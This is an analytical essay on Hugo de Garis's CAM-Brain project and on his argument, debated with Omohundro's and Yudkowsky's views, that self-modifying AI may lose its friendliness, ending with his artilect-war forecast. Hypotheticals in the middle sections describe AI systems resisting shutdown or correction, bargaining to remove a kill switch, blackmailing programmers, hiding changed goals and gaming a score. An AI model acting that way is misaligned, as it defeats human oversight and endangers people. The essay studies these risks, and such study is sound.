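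The modules also could not learn, because their wiring stayed fixed once they had evolved. De Garis and colleagues were at first content with this, since tens of thousands of fixed modules would be complicated enough. They later suggested that signals circulating inside a module might act as a memory, in which case one could try to evolve a module that behaved like Pavlov's dog, responding at first to "meat" but not to "bell", and then to "bell" after receiving the two together. They did not report evolving such a module.

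*Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (de Garis, Buller et al., 2001) presented some of the first experiments on the actual hardware. A run of 100 generations with a population of 100 took a few seconds. The experiments concerned single modules, and de Garis and his co-authors wrote that these had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them.

### The kitten that stayed on the screen

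That paper appeared in the year for which de Garis had promised a complete brain. In December 1997 the Australian writer Damien Broderick copied the schedule from de Garis's website and posted it to a mailing list. His post, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (Broderick, 1997), quotes all the forecasts below. De Garis had set the first of them in 1993 and still expected to meet it.

| Forecast | Outcome |
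|---|---|
| A brain of a billion neurons by 2001 | A machine with room for 75 million |
| The CAM-Brain Machine ready by summer 1998 | Genobyte finished the first one in 1999 |
| 10,000 modules evolved in 1998 and 1999 | Tests of single modules, published in 2001 |
| A robot kitten built by April 1999 | Still a simulation in 2001 |
| A brain of 10 million modules by 2005 | A plan, in 2005, for tens of thousands of modules on a PC |

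De Garis's forecasts were inconsistent. In 1997 he had in mind a million modules of about 100 neurons each by 2002. That is about 100 million neurons, a tenth of the billion he promised for 2001.

The kitten was called Robokoneko, Japanese for "robot child cat". It was to be about 25 centimetres long, with a camera, microphones and touch sensors. The machine was far too big for it to carry, so the brain would control it by radio. De Garis and colleagues openly said that they had chosen something cute to attract media attention, which would help them get funding after 2001.

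The machine could not solve one problem in evolving the kitten's movements, which was that a real robot would take far too long to try out 60,000 ways of walking. The group had to use a simulation instead, but *Building Artificial Brains* (McLennan 1999), a student paper for Douglas Hofstadter's course "AI: Hope and Hype", reports that even the simulated kitten was too slow on a PC. The group therefore used a crude block model and set the first genomes by hand to roughly suitable values. The block kitten evolved ways to walk, veer left, bow, arch its back, stretch and do a "breast stroke". The group planned to refine these movements on the full simulation and then on a real robot, but by March 1999 it had evolved them only on the block model.

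A reporter who later visited Genobyte saw a more lifelike kitten walk, jump and prance across Korkin's laptop. The reporter probably saw movements evolved in simulation software rather than a brain controlling a kitten. Korkin told the reporter that the genome was a sequence of motor actions, and he and de Garis had written that commercial simulation software would evolve the movements first, which would then serve as targets for the modules. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself* instead credits the movements to the machine's neural network.

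### Half a million dollars and a month of use

De Garis moved to Starlab in Brussels in February 2000, about two months after research on the first machine began. Times Higher Education reported that his group planned to design the architecture for a brain of 64,000 modules that year, and that he also hoped to build a second machine that could handle a billion neurons.

Another post, *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002), gives de Garis's own account of what happened. Starlab agreed to pay half a million dollars for a machine, which arrived in the summer of 2000. The building had inadequate air conditioning, and switching the machine on often cut off the power. The machine worked properly once Starlab moved to a larger building, but de Garis thought the chief executive had already decided it was a dud and had stopped reading his emails about it.

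Starlab had not paid the full price for the machine. According to de Garis, the colleague who designed the hardware could update it over the internet, and eventually used this connection to switch it off. De Garis had invested $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and did not want to confront the chief executive. He left for his summer conferences in 2001 expecting a loan to settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt. He had seen the machine run for only about a month and described its speed as "breath taking".

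Genobyte had built four machines, and by 2002 de Garis supposed that most were sitting unused. The company could not have built many more to the same design, because Xilinx had stopped making the chip they used. The chip was unusually well suited to evolving circuits because it could accept random strings of bits without damage and change a small part of a circuit without reloading the rest.

This is one man's version of a bitter quarrel. It plausibly explains why the work stopped in 2001, but not why the project missed its 1998 and 1999 deadlines, which came before Starlab. A month of use was far too short to show whether the machine could have produced a brain.

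### Utah, Wuhan and Xiamen

De Garis became an associate professor at Utah State University in September 2001. He promised a second machine with a "more evolvable" neural model, and a new machine and brain every five years after that, according to KurzweilAI's *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department* (2001).

Within a year, de Garis was working on something else. He told Broderick's readers, through his website, that his group no longer spoke of evolving networks. He argued that a quantum computer would make evolutionary algorithms largely redundant because it could score every possible genome at once. But scoring all the genomes at once does not by itself reveal which is best, and the quantum computers of 2002 could handle only a few bits, not 91,008.

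By 2005 he was evolving networks again. In *Building a cheaper artificial brain*, De Garis, Ce and Batty (2005) replaced the half-million-dollar machine with a PC, a commercial FPGA board and a small wheeled robot, which together cost less than $3,000. The board would evolve the modules one at a time and the PC would run them together. The robot would find unexploded cluster bomblets and collect them in one place. Chips had improved so much that price was no longer an obstacle. After moving to Wuhan University in China, De Garis (2006) wrote in *Hardware Accelerators for Evolving Building Block Modules for Artificial Brains* that the major challenge was working out how to put the modules together.

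His last attempt was the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, which had about 20 people and a budget of 10.5 million RMB (about $1.5 million) for 2008 to 2011. It aimed to build an artificial brain of 10,000 to 50,000 modules to control a two-legged robot. *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, describes the first six months of work.

The team had a new neural model that could take in a colour photograph of 60 × 60 pixels. They used three photographs of one person and six of two other people to evolve a module that also recognised the first person in new photographs. They evolved detectors for shoes and mobile phones in the same way. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 percent of the time, and a face detector rejected shoes about as often.

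The manufacturer supplied software for the robot's movements, including walking, so the team did not try to evolve them, although de Garis had first thought of building brains after evolving a pair of legs that walked.

Using dummy modules, the team found that a PC was now powerful enough to run tens of thousands in real time. But in October 2008 the team had not written the software to connect real modules. It planned to do so in November and then test a first "micro-brain" of about a dozen modules, roughly as many as de Garis had run on his Macintosh in the early 1990s.

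*The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) still presented the work as a project to build a brain from tens of thousands of modules. De Garis had retired in 2010, before the four years were up. Singularity Weblog reports that he has since studied pure mathematics and mathematical physics and put his lectures on YouTube.

### Whether a complete brain ever ran

The CAM-Brain project almost certainly never produced a working artificial brain. De Garis wrote in 2002 that it had "died prematurely", and neither he nor his colleagues describe a working brain of even a hundred modules in any of these accounts.

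The one apparent exception is the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records*, which listed the CAM-Brain Machine as the world's most complex artificial brain, with 74.5 million neurons. That figure is the capacity of the machine's larger version, which had room for 64,640 modules of 1,152 neurons each. De Garis's group was still finding out what a single module could do, and filling the machine would have required people to define and evolve all 64,640.

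### Whether the modules could have added up to a mind

McLennan noticed a contradiction in the plan. De Garis's group believed people could not design a module of a thousand neurons, yet expected people to design the connections among 32,000 modules. McLennan thought designing the connections was much harder and found it odd that nobody had considered evolving them too.

De Garis had mentioned that possibility in 1996. It would have been slow but perhaps not hopeless. Testing 10,000 wirings of a full brain for ten seconds each would have taken the machine about 28 hours, plus the time to simulate the kitten. But someone would first have had to supply the modules, and 10,000 trials would have covered very few of the possible wirings.

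McLennan's comparison is also a little unfair to human designers. Engineers often build systems too large for anyone to fully understand, because they can rely on each part to meet its specification. De Garis's modules were harder to rely on, because the group knew how a module responded to its test inputs, but in a brain it would receive the imperfect outputs of other modules. In 2006, de Garis worried about "unwanted synergy" between them.

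Small errors could accumulate across the Xiamen detectors. If a brain had 1,000 detectors, and each wrongly responded to 5 percent of the objects it should reject, an average of about 50 would respond wrongly to any object the robot saw. De Garis and colleagues hoped that the brain would recognise an object as new when no detector responded, and would then evolve a detector for it on the spot. But with even 100 such detectors making independent errors, only about 0.6 percent of new objects would trigger no response. Better detectors would help, as would a module that picked out the strongest response, though de Garis and colleagues had warned in their technical report that such a module might not be easy to build.

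The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later joined the China-Brain Project, published a sympathetic profile of de Garis on his website during the Starlab years. *Hugo de Garis* identifies the fitness function as the machine's main limitation, because a person had to specify what output each input should produce. That is possible for a timer or a shoe detector, but nobody can write down in advance the right answers for getting on with other minds. The same problem would have arisen when the kitten had to decide when to stop playing and look for its owner.

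The neural networks behind the capable AI of the 2020s avoid much of this problem because their makers train each network as a whole, so its parts adjust to one another. De Garis's modules evolved separately and did not change afterward.

De Garis blamed people and money for the end of the CAM-Brain Machine, but he also recognised technical faults. With Korkin and their ATR colleague Katsunori Shimohara, he wrote that one-bit signals might have limited what the modules could evolve to do. The networks in his doctoral work had used signals of eight to ten bits and had evolved remarkably well, though they also had limits. He had accepted simpler signals to fit the model onto the chips, gaining speed but losing some of the flexibility that had made him believe in evolving networks.

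He did not think better signals would be enough to produce a mind. "We still haven't a clue how the brain works," he said in Goertzel's profile. He thought real AI was "still many decades away" and would have to wait until people could scan a brain in detail and study the results on far more powerful computers. He expected that later technology to produce the godlike machines he was already warning about.

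## De Garis's argument that an evolving mind cannot be kept friendly

De Garis gave his reasons for the warning before he had any special hardware. In May 1989, as a doctoral student in Brussels, he wrote an essay on artilects, his word for artificial intellects far above any human. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the uranium atom would lead. He noted that people could at least control an atomic bomb because it was "totally stupid". He argued that an artilect might turn against people even if it was made friendly at the start.

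### From self-experiment to lost sympathy

His argument has five steps:

1. A machine far more intelligent than people will be able to modify itself. It will perform "Darwinian experiments" on itself or its parts and keep the changes that succeed.
2. To recognise a success, the machine needs a standard. It can judge its lower-level structures by higher-level ones, but nothing in the machine judges the highest. De Garis called these top structures "givens".
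3. If the machine changes its givens, it has no standard left by which to judge the result. In biology the measure of success is survival, and the machine may have no alternative to using the same measure.
4. The changes are partly random, and people cannot foresee their effects because that would take more intelligence than they have.
5. The "moral circuits" that made the machine sympathetic to people may therefore change, and people can only watch.

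De Garis imagined a shortage of materials in which the artilects decide to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species. He pointed out that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms, and suggested that artilects might come to see people the same way.

De Garis argued only that people could never rule out artilects becoming hostile. His case therefore depends on how the risk accumulates. Suppose that each change has a 1 percent chance of destroying the machine's concern for people, and that nothing restores it. The concern then has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 changes and a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500. But if the machine gets better at checking its work, so that the risk halves with every change, the total risk stays below 2 percent however many changes follow.

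### Obedient machines and Darwinian artilects

De Garis accepted that people would build machines that showed real intelligence but remained "totally obedient". He worried instead about the "Darwinian artilect", a machine intelligent enough to modify itself and search for new structures and behaviours. He thought it naive to expect such a machine to be docile.

The distinction is useful, but de Garis also wrote that an artilect is beyond human control "by definition". That definition doesn't rule out building something in between, such as a machine that redesigns its memory and reasoning but leaves its concern for people alone. It also doesn't show that people have to go beyond obedient machines. When a reader later asked why people should not stop just short of the artilect, he cited the religious appeal of creating godlike creatures and gave no technical reason.

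### Why Asimov's laws would not hold

Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his science fiction three built-in laws. They had to keep people from harm, follow orders and preserve themselves, with earlier laws taking priority over later ones. De Garis wrote that "Asimov's robots were not artilects." He thought the laws unsuitable for machines that make random changes to themselves to see what helps, because the changes could alter the laws too.

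Another reader proposed putting "respect for humanity" into the BIOS, the basic software that connects a computer's operating system to its hardware, so that each generation of machines would copy it to the next. De Garis (2001) replied in *The Artilect War* that engineers could not control an evolved brain in this way because its circuits would interact in too many unexpected ways. He added that random mutations in the instructions for growing circuits would produce different circuits and so different behaviour, and that a sufficiently intelligent artilect could undo the programming.

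The first answer is the strongest, because nobody knows how to write "respect for humanity" as a circuit. The second works only if mutation can reach the protected part. Computers can copy a file exactly and check the copy, so engineers could mutate the rest of the machine and leave that part alone. The third works only if the artilect would want to undo the programming, which is the point in dispute.

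Douglas Lenat ran into a small version of the problem around 1980 with Eurisko, a program that wrote and scored its own rules of thumb. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) quotes his account. One rule earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable finding. Another was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted, but luckily it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Since the rules could alter any safeguard in code they could access, Lenat put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

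This effectively protected some of the givens from change, and it worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then developing a theory of "Friendly AI" at the Singularity Institute, expected this approach to work early in any AI's development but not in the long run. He proposed banning changes to the goal system and relaxing the ban only as the AI became able to predict what a particular change would do.

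De Garis also doubted that people could rely on a kill switch. If the artilect were a network, destroying it might do as much harm as destroying the internet. An artilect that knew about its kill switch might offer someone a cure for cancer in return for removing the switch.

### Circuits that nobody can predict

In his 1989 essay, de Garis said little about how people would build the first artilects. In his 2001 book, he argued that people would have to evolve them, because nobody could design a brain with a quadrillion connections. He thought a patient person might work out, step by step, how one evolved module behaved, but that this would not help anyone design the next. He therefore saw no way to calculate the risk of building artilects, and he expected the Terrans, who opposed building them, to emphasize this. He repeated the point in a shorter paper, also called *The Artilect War*,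 while he was directing the China-Brain Project.

De Garis expected supporters of artilects to suggest testing each model in the factory, since people do not always need to understand a machine before they trust it. He answered on the Terrans' behalf that a machine of human intelligence could be dangerous during the test, especially if its intelligence suddenly increased. Yudkowsky saw a further difficulty in that an AI whose goals had changed might realise that its best course was to pretend they had not. He suggested a "flight recorder" that would store every input, so that people could reconstruct any past state of the AI and search for the moment when it decided to hide something, but he admitted that this would be very expensive.

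De Garis's claim that artilects have to evolve fits poorly with another of his forecasts. He expected neuroscience to produce an "intelligence theory" that would explain from the circuitry why Einstein's brain was better than most, and would let brain builders rely more on ordinary engineering. He had already written in 1989 that artilects might discover new principles of intelligence and use them to restructure themselves. A machine with such a theory would have less need for random changes. He could still answer that people could know what makes a brain intelligent without knowing what it will want.

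### Would a machine let its goals change?

In de Garis's third step, a machine that has changed its highest standards has nothing by which to judge the result. But it could judge the change in advance, by the standards it still has. Omohundro (2008) argued on these grounds in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions, which give each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

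Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), transcribed from a March 2008 talk, gives the example of a machine that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend its future working against what it now wants, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. A machine that cared about people would have the same reason to protect that concern.

This depends on whether the machine judges a change of goals by its present goals or by its new ones. Suppose that it could replace its concern for people with the goal of counting to ten. The change would look excellent if the machine judged it by the new goal, because counting to ten is easy, but disastrous if it judged by the present goal, because it would stop looking after anyone. Omohundro's argument covers machines that judge by their present goals, and a builder would have to make sure that a machine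 did so.

Omohundro agreed with de Garis that it was hopeless to try to stop a powerful system from improving itself. He thought it would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other machines to do the forbidden work. But he disagreed with de Garis about what the system would choose to change in itself.

He allowed three exceptions. A machine might have a strange goal about its own utility function, such as wanting the stored value to be zero. It might delete parts of a very large utility function that it never expected to use. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge, and let others know, to deter attacks. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. The desire for revenge and the two bargains matter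 most for de Garis's argument, because they could arise wherever artilects compete. A machine that cared about people might even decide to care less so that nobody could blackmail it by threatening them, which would change its goals without any random mutation.

Even a machine that tries to keep its goals may fail. Omohundro expected such a machine to study itself closely and state its goals explicitly before changing itself. That would be hard for a mind with evolved circuits, whose concern for people might be spread across thousands of modules. De Garis thought even artilects would probably not understand the mechanisms behind their own behaviour. If he was right, an artilect might accidentally damage its concern for people while trying to preserve it.

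An evolved mind might also have conflicting goals. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could travel in circles forever. He expected machines to remove such inconsistencies. To remove this one, the traveller would have to reverse at least one of the three preferences, and the preferences do not determine which. An artilect whose concern for people conflicted with its other preferences might drop that concern.

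A cautious artilect could refuse any change whose effects it could not check. It would then improve more slowly, which would matter little if it were alone but could be a serious disadvantage if it had rivals.

Goal preservation also helps only if the original goals are good. Omohundro's chess-playing robot resists being switched off because it could then no longer play chess, and the 2013 paper adds that it would also resist anyone who wanted it to play checkers. A machine with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare would resist correction just as firmly. Omohundro's reply therefore weakens de Garis's reason for fearing that a friendly machine will change, but it gives people a new reason to worry about whether they made the machine friendly to begin with.

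### Random changes compared with deliberate ones

De Garis's fourth step assumes that an artilect would improve itself partly by chance. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely except in very immature AI. He imagined an AI with 1,000 units of computing power to use for improving itself, where testing a proposed change takes 10 units.

| Changes tried | Units spent thinking about each | Units spent testing each | Total |
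|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0 (random changes) | 10 | 1,000 |

Whether many random changes are better than one well-considered change depends on how much the thinking helps. If a random change has one chance in a thousand of being an improvement, 100 of them have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one improvement. A single well-considered change is better if its chance of being an improvement is higher than that. Yudkowsky expected random changes to be worthwhile only for very small parts, such as a routine for sorting a list.

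He had no experiment to prove this, and he admitted that people and evolution had never been compared fairly, because nobody has the patience to try a billion improvements by hand. De Garis would have answered that thinking helps little when a system is too complex to predict. But an artilect would be far better at predicting than de Garis was, so he could not assume that it would work on itself the way he worked on his modules.

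### When survival becomes the measure

De Garis was cautious about the third step, writing that it was "just possible" that an artilect had no alternative to survival as its standard. He also saw that survival means little for something that cannot die. A new artilect might be practically immortal, and might not accept "being 'terminated'" when its parents judged it a failed experiment. He wrote that artilects could deal with their growing number by limiting their experiments and stagnating, replacing old artilects with new ones, or migrating into space.

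An artilect that tests changes on its parts needs none of these. It can run two versions of a vision system, judge by its own goals which one sees better, keep that one and delete the other. Survival becomes the standard only when whole variants compete and no one chooses, by any goal, which of them continue.

Even then, the trait that helps a variant survive need not be a desire to survive. Yudkowsky imagined a tournament that repeatedly copies an AI, mutates the copies at random and keeps the best chess players. The winners would evolve an instinct to preserve their pawns but not their own memory, because losing is the only threat to that memory in the tournament. A wish to reproduce would not help them either, since they are copied only for winning.

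In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich make a similar case against Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. They reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it. The evolution of an artilect that chose its own changes would be far from purely Darwinian.

This reply is weaker for a population of artilects. Each might design its successors carefully, but the ones that got more computers and made more copies of themselves would still become more common. This is natural selection, even though no change is random. De Garis's argument therefore applies better to many competing artilects than to the single self-experimenting machine he usually described.

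An artilect may also protect itself without having evolved to do so. Omohundro's robot tries to stay switched on so that it can play chess. Its goal is still to play chess, and a machine that preserved itself in order to help people would still have the goal of helping them. De Garis's argument holds only if survival replaces the original goal instead of just serving it.

### Yudkowsky's case for avoiding evolution

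Yudkowsky agreed with de Garis that evolution endangers friendliness. His chess tournament shows why more clearly than the argument about givens does. If the original AI was friendly, nothing in the tournament would keep it friendly, because friendliness does not help win games. A mutation that removed friendliness and freed computing time for chess would count as an improvement. This could happen without any artilect choosing its own standards, because the people who run the tournament have chosen a standard that leaves friendliness out.

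De Garis thought anyone who wanted artilects would have to accept this danger. Yudkowsky instead concluded, "Don't use evolution." He wanted an AI to improve itself deliberately, with an accurate picture of its own goals, so that it could reject changes that would harm those goals.

Yudkowsky also considered how to make evolution safer in case someone used it anyway. A mature friendly AI could copy itself into a tournament and check every mutation for harm to friendliness. The first check would use a tenth of the available computing power and should catch everything. The second would use all of it. If the second check caught anything the first had missed, the AI should treat this as a catastrophe and abandon the tournament. He reasoned that for every harmful mutation that got past both checks, the second would catch a thousand that the first had missed, so there would be ample warning.

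That figure depends on the second check rarely missing what the first one misses. But the same AI would design both checks, and if its idea of friendliness were mistaken, both could miss the same mutation. Yudkowsky still considered directed evolution substantially less safe than deliberate self-improvement, and could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe. He worried that evolutionary projects might succeed first anyway, because the method was popular among academics and might attract ten times as much money and hardware.

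His own alternative had not been built. It also required a mind that understands itself well enough to predict the effects of changing itself, and de Garis thought such a mind unlikely. If it cannot exist, avoiding evolution removes one source of harmful changes but leaves the AI unable to recognise harmful changes from other sources.

### The modules de Garis was actually building

Very little of this argument applies to the CAM-Brain Machine, whose modules did not change once evolved and did not set goals for one another. A robot kitten with 32,000 such modules might have behaved in alarming ways that nobody could explain, but it could not have rewritten its moral circuits.

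De Garis's reply about Asimov treats loss of understanding and loss of stability as the same problem. An evolved brain that never changes is stable, even though it may be impossible to understand. A program that people wrote line by line may be unstable if it then rewrites itself, however easy it was to understand at first. De Garis himself raised a case that doesn't involve evolution when he imagined people asking how they could be sure that household robots would keep learning only friendly things.

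People who do not know how a brain produces kindness will struggle to notice when a change has weakened it. Yudkowsky thought that evolving separate components was less dangerous than evolving whole minds, because each component had its own test and developers could leave the goal system out of the tournament. But he did not consider even that method friendly.

If de Garis had wanted moral circuits in his artificial brain, someone would have had to write a fitness function for them. A module might have scored perfectly on every dilemma its builders thought of by exploiting some regularity in the test, as Axelrod's strategies exploited their eight fixed opponents. The artilect would then have lacked concern for people from the start, even if it had never changed itself.

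## The artilect war forecast and its reception

De Garis expected the killing to start with a war between people over whether to build artilects. In an interview with Vice during his years at Xiamen, he rejected the idea of humans fighting machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He thought people would become alarmed before the machines were very intelligent, and would then turn on one another.

His forecast has five steps:

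1. The technology of the 21st century makes artilects possible.
2. Nobody can guarantee that artilects will treat people well.
3. Humanity divides into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who want to prevent it, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves.
4. The Terrans attack while they still can.
5. Both sides have late-21st-century weapons, and billions of people die.

De Garis called this logic "relentless", but the war could be unlikely even if each step leading to it were likely. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening after the earlier ones, the chance of war would be about 33 percent. The second step depends on his argument that an evolving mind may stop being friendly. The others are claims about technology and politics.

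### A trillion trillion times faster than a brain

In his 2008 paper, de Garis estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, and that each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He expected chips to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. An object the size of an apple has roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom could switch 10¹⁵ times a second, the object would process 10³⁹ bits a second, which he rounded up to 10⁴⁰, about a trillion trillion times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would be a trillion times faster still.

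Commercial chips were still far from storing one bit per atom in 2020. Some of de Garis's colleagues also accused him of confusing speed with intelligence. He replied that nature had already assembled molecules into intelligent beings, so science could eventually copy the method. By 2008 he conceded that the fastest supercomputers nearly matched the brain's speed but were far from intelligent. He expected molecule-sized robots to explore the brain and provide the knowledge needed to close the gap. Companies have since built capable AI without such robots or atomic memory, so the first step of his argument now looks stronger than the reasons he gave for it.

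### What each camp wants

In his 2001 text, de Garis based the Cosmists' case on scale. People live about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, while an artilect could live forever, explore that universe and perhaps understand it. He expected this prospect to inspire religious awe in people who, like him, could not believe in traditional religions. He also thought that striving was part of human nature. He predicted that once the whole world was rich, a "global ennui" would set in, and building artilects would be the only goal large enough to relieve it.

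De Garis added two reasons why Cosmists might win even if few people shared these feelings. First, conversational computers, household robots and teaching machines would become the world's largest industry, so millions of livelihoods would depend on making them a little more intelligent each year. Second, neither the United States nor China could safely let the other build better robot soldiers. He expected governments to protect their military laboratories even against a Terran majority.

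The Terrans argue that because nobody can calculate the risk from artilects, the only safe number of them is zero. In their view, sending the Cosmists into deep space would not help, because their artilects could come back. De Garis also gave the Terrans an argument that does not depend on whether artilects are dangerous. If billions of people fear the machines in their homes, the fear itself makes their lives worse, and that is a reason to remove its cause.

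The Cyborgs want to experience being artilects instead of watching others build them. Some also hope that if everyone merges with machines, there will be nobody left to fight. De Garis thought this hope naive, because people would not all change at the same rate. He asked readers to imagine a mother who adds a grain of advanced computing material to her newborn's brain. The child would look human, but by his figures only about a trillionth of its mental capacity would go to human thoughts. Terrans would see it as an "artilect in human disguise" and hate it as much as any other artilect.

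In 2001 he treated the Cyborgs mainly as a subgroup of the Cosmists, partly to keep the story simple. By 2008 he counted them as a third camp, though the Terrans in his forecast still did not distinguish them from the Cosmists.

### How the fighting starts

In the 2001 version, the trouble begins with an accident or a crime. A household robot might poison its owners, or a network of artilects might blackmail its programmers for more hardware. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence. Some countries refuse at first because their economies depend on the industry, but every government eventually adopts it. The Cosmists go underground, and a few hundred of them found a colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. There they build artilects, along with weapons to deter an attack, such as self-copying machines that eat the Earth's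 plants. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other.

By 2008 de Garis had moved the start of the war to Earth. He expected a world government by mid-century. The Terrans would seize it in a coup and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists, having followed the Terrans' arguments for years, would be armed and ready.

The Terrans justify the first strike by comparing death tolls. In a world of 8 billion people, killing 4 million Cosmists would kill fewer people on average than accepting a risk of extinction above 0.05 percent. But that assumes the Cosmists cannot retaliate. If the war killed 4 billion people, it would save lives on average only if the risk of extinction were above 50 percent. Terrans could reply that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

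De Garis compared the standoff with the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which never fought each other directly. His best reason for expecting a different outcome is that each year of waiting would bring the Cosmists closer to machines that could defeat any human army. This fourth step is still the least well supported in his argument, because Terran leaders would have to choose a war that they knew might kill half of humanity.

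### From 200 million deaths to "gigadeath"

De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, estimated that about 200 million people died for political reasons in the 20th century, including in purges and genocides. "Extrapolating up the graph" to the late 21st century, he arrived at billions of deaths, or "gigadeath". In 2008 he raised the 20th-century figure to 300 million without explaining why.

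A single total for one century cannot show a trend, but the 2008 paper graphs deaths in individual wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If the last figure was 75 million, deaths rose 75-fold in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. Another 75-fold rise over the next 130 years would give 5.6 billion deaths in 2075, so extrapolating from the graph does lead to gigadeath.

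But the answer depends on where the curve starts. Historians usually put the Napoleonic Wars' death toll at several million. De Garis also left out China's Taiping Rebellion, which ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people, mostly without industrial weapons.

| Starting point | Rise by 1945 | Deaths in 2075 at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million deaths (de Garis's figure) | 75-fold in 130 years | 5.6 billion |
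| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million deaths | 15-fold in 130 years | 1.1 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million deaths | 3.75-fold in 81 years | 0.6 billion |

The graph also leaves out every war between 1945 and the artilect war. No war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War's death toll, so a curve that included them would turn downwards. But a full nuclear war could have killed hundreds of millions of people at any time since the 1960s, and its effects on harvests might have killed many more. Billions of deaths is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a major war with future weapons could do. The graph adds no evidence for that estimate and cannot show how likely such a war is.

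De Garis also cited polls of his audiences as evidence that the conflict would be bitter. At his talks, he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 percent did. These audiences had chosen to attend a talk about artilects and had just heard a Cosmist give it. De Garis himself thought that most people would side with the Terrans once the danger was real. In his 2001 story, the war is between a few hundred colonists and the rest of the world, so it does not require an even split.

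### How the dates moved

Before he forecast an artilect war, de Garis (1989) predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* that the politics of the 21st century would center on which species should be dominant, and he called for a world conference on the subject. He expected researchers to learn within two human generations how to achieve brainlike function in a computer with as many artificial neurons as the brain.

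| Source | What de Garis expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 article | A political struggle over "species dominance" | 21st century |
| 2001 text | A vigorous debate among intellectuals, then a ban, a secret colony and war | Debate by 2010, war late in the century |
| 2005 book | A war that kills billions | Late 21st century |
| 2008 paper | A Terran coup and first strike | World government by mid-century, war late in the century |
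| 2012 interview | Terrans at war with both Cosmists and Cyborgs | Issue mainstream by 2014, war after 2050 |

De Garis hardly changed his forecast date for the war after 2001, but he kept pushing back the date when he expected a public debate about it. In February 2001, he bet that the issue would be on everyone's mind within a few years. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reported that de Garis then expected it to be mainstream by 2014, with help from a Hollywood film on which he was a consultant. Most people did not begin to argue about superhuman AI until after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

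De Garis expected the debate to start earlier than it did. In 2001 he also doubted that artificial brains would reach human intelligence within 50 years, a forecast that now looks too slow. The debate may therefore have much less time than he expected before machines reach that level.

### Why he kept building brains

De Garis presented both sides for about ten years without choosing one, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for expecting everyone else to choose. He then declared himself a Cosmist, though not wholeheartedly. "So publicly I'm Terran," he wrote. "Privately I'm Cosmist." He wanted to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain but not of gigadeath.

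He explained his choice with a story. An extraterrestrial visits Earth three billion years ago, when it has only single-celled life, and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger, which means no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. De Garis thought this would obviously be a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria". He believed that people who refused to build artilects would cause a similar loss.

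The story is persuasive because readers are glad that people exist and do not mind what happened to the bacteria. But the bacteria had no plans and lost nothing that mattered to them, whereas people can object to being replaced, and the story gives no reason to ignore their objections.

De Garis also tried to quantify the loss, writing that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. This figure is close to his estimate of how many times faster than a brain it would be. But if worth depended on processing speed, the supercomputers of 2008 would already have been worth almost as much as a person, which he did not believe.

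In his February 2001 essay, he called the extinction of humanity a smaller tragedy than never seeing artilects born. He was less certain in the longer text of the same year, where he asked himself whether he would continue if he knew that billions of people would die. His "cold Cosmist side" said yes, but the rest of him found the idea repulsive, and he concluded that he would have to live with the dilemma.

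An online newsletter called de Garis a "technoquack" for warning of a disaster that he was helping to bring about, while he looked for a Hollywood agent. De Garis, who said he often heard this charge, replied that stopping now would be premature, because for the next 30 or 40 years artificial brains would do dull and dangerous work and make the world richer. He added that other people would continue the research without him. He also argued that brain builders had a duty to raise the alarm while humanity could still choose to stop them, because they could see the danger decades before the public.

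The first answer conflicts with his own forecast. He had argued that the industry would be so useful, with so many jobs, fortunes and armies depending on it, that stopping it would be almost impossible. If so, 30 profitable years would remove much of the choice he wanted to preserve. He called this process "creeping Cosmism". His timetable therefore favoured the Cosmists, although his warning was sincere and could have harmed his funding.

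### Critics and replies

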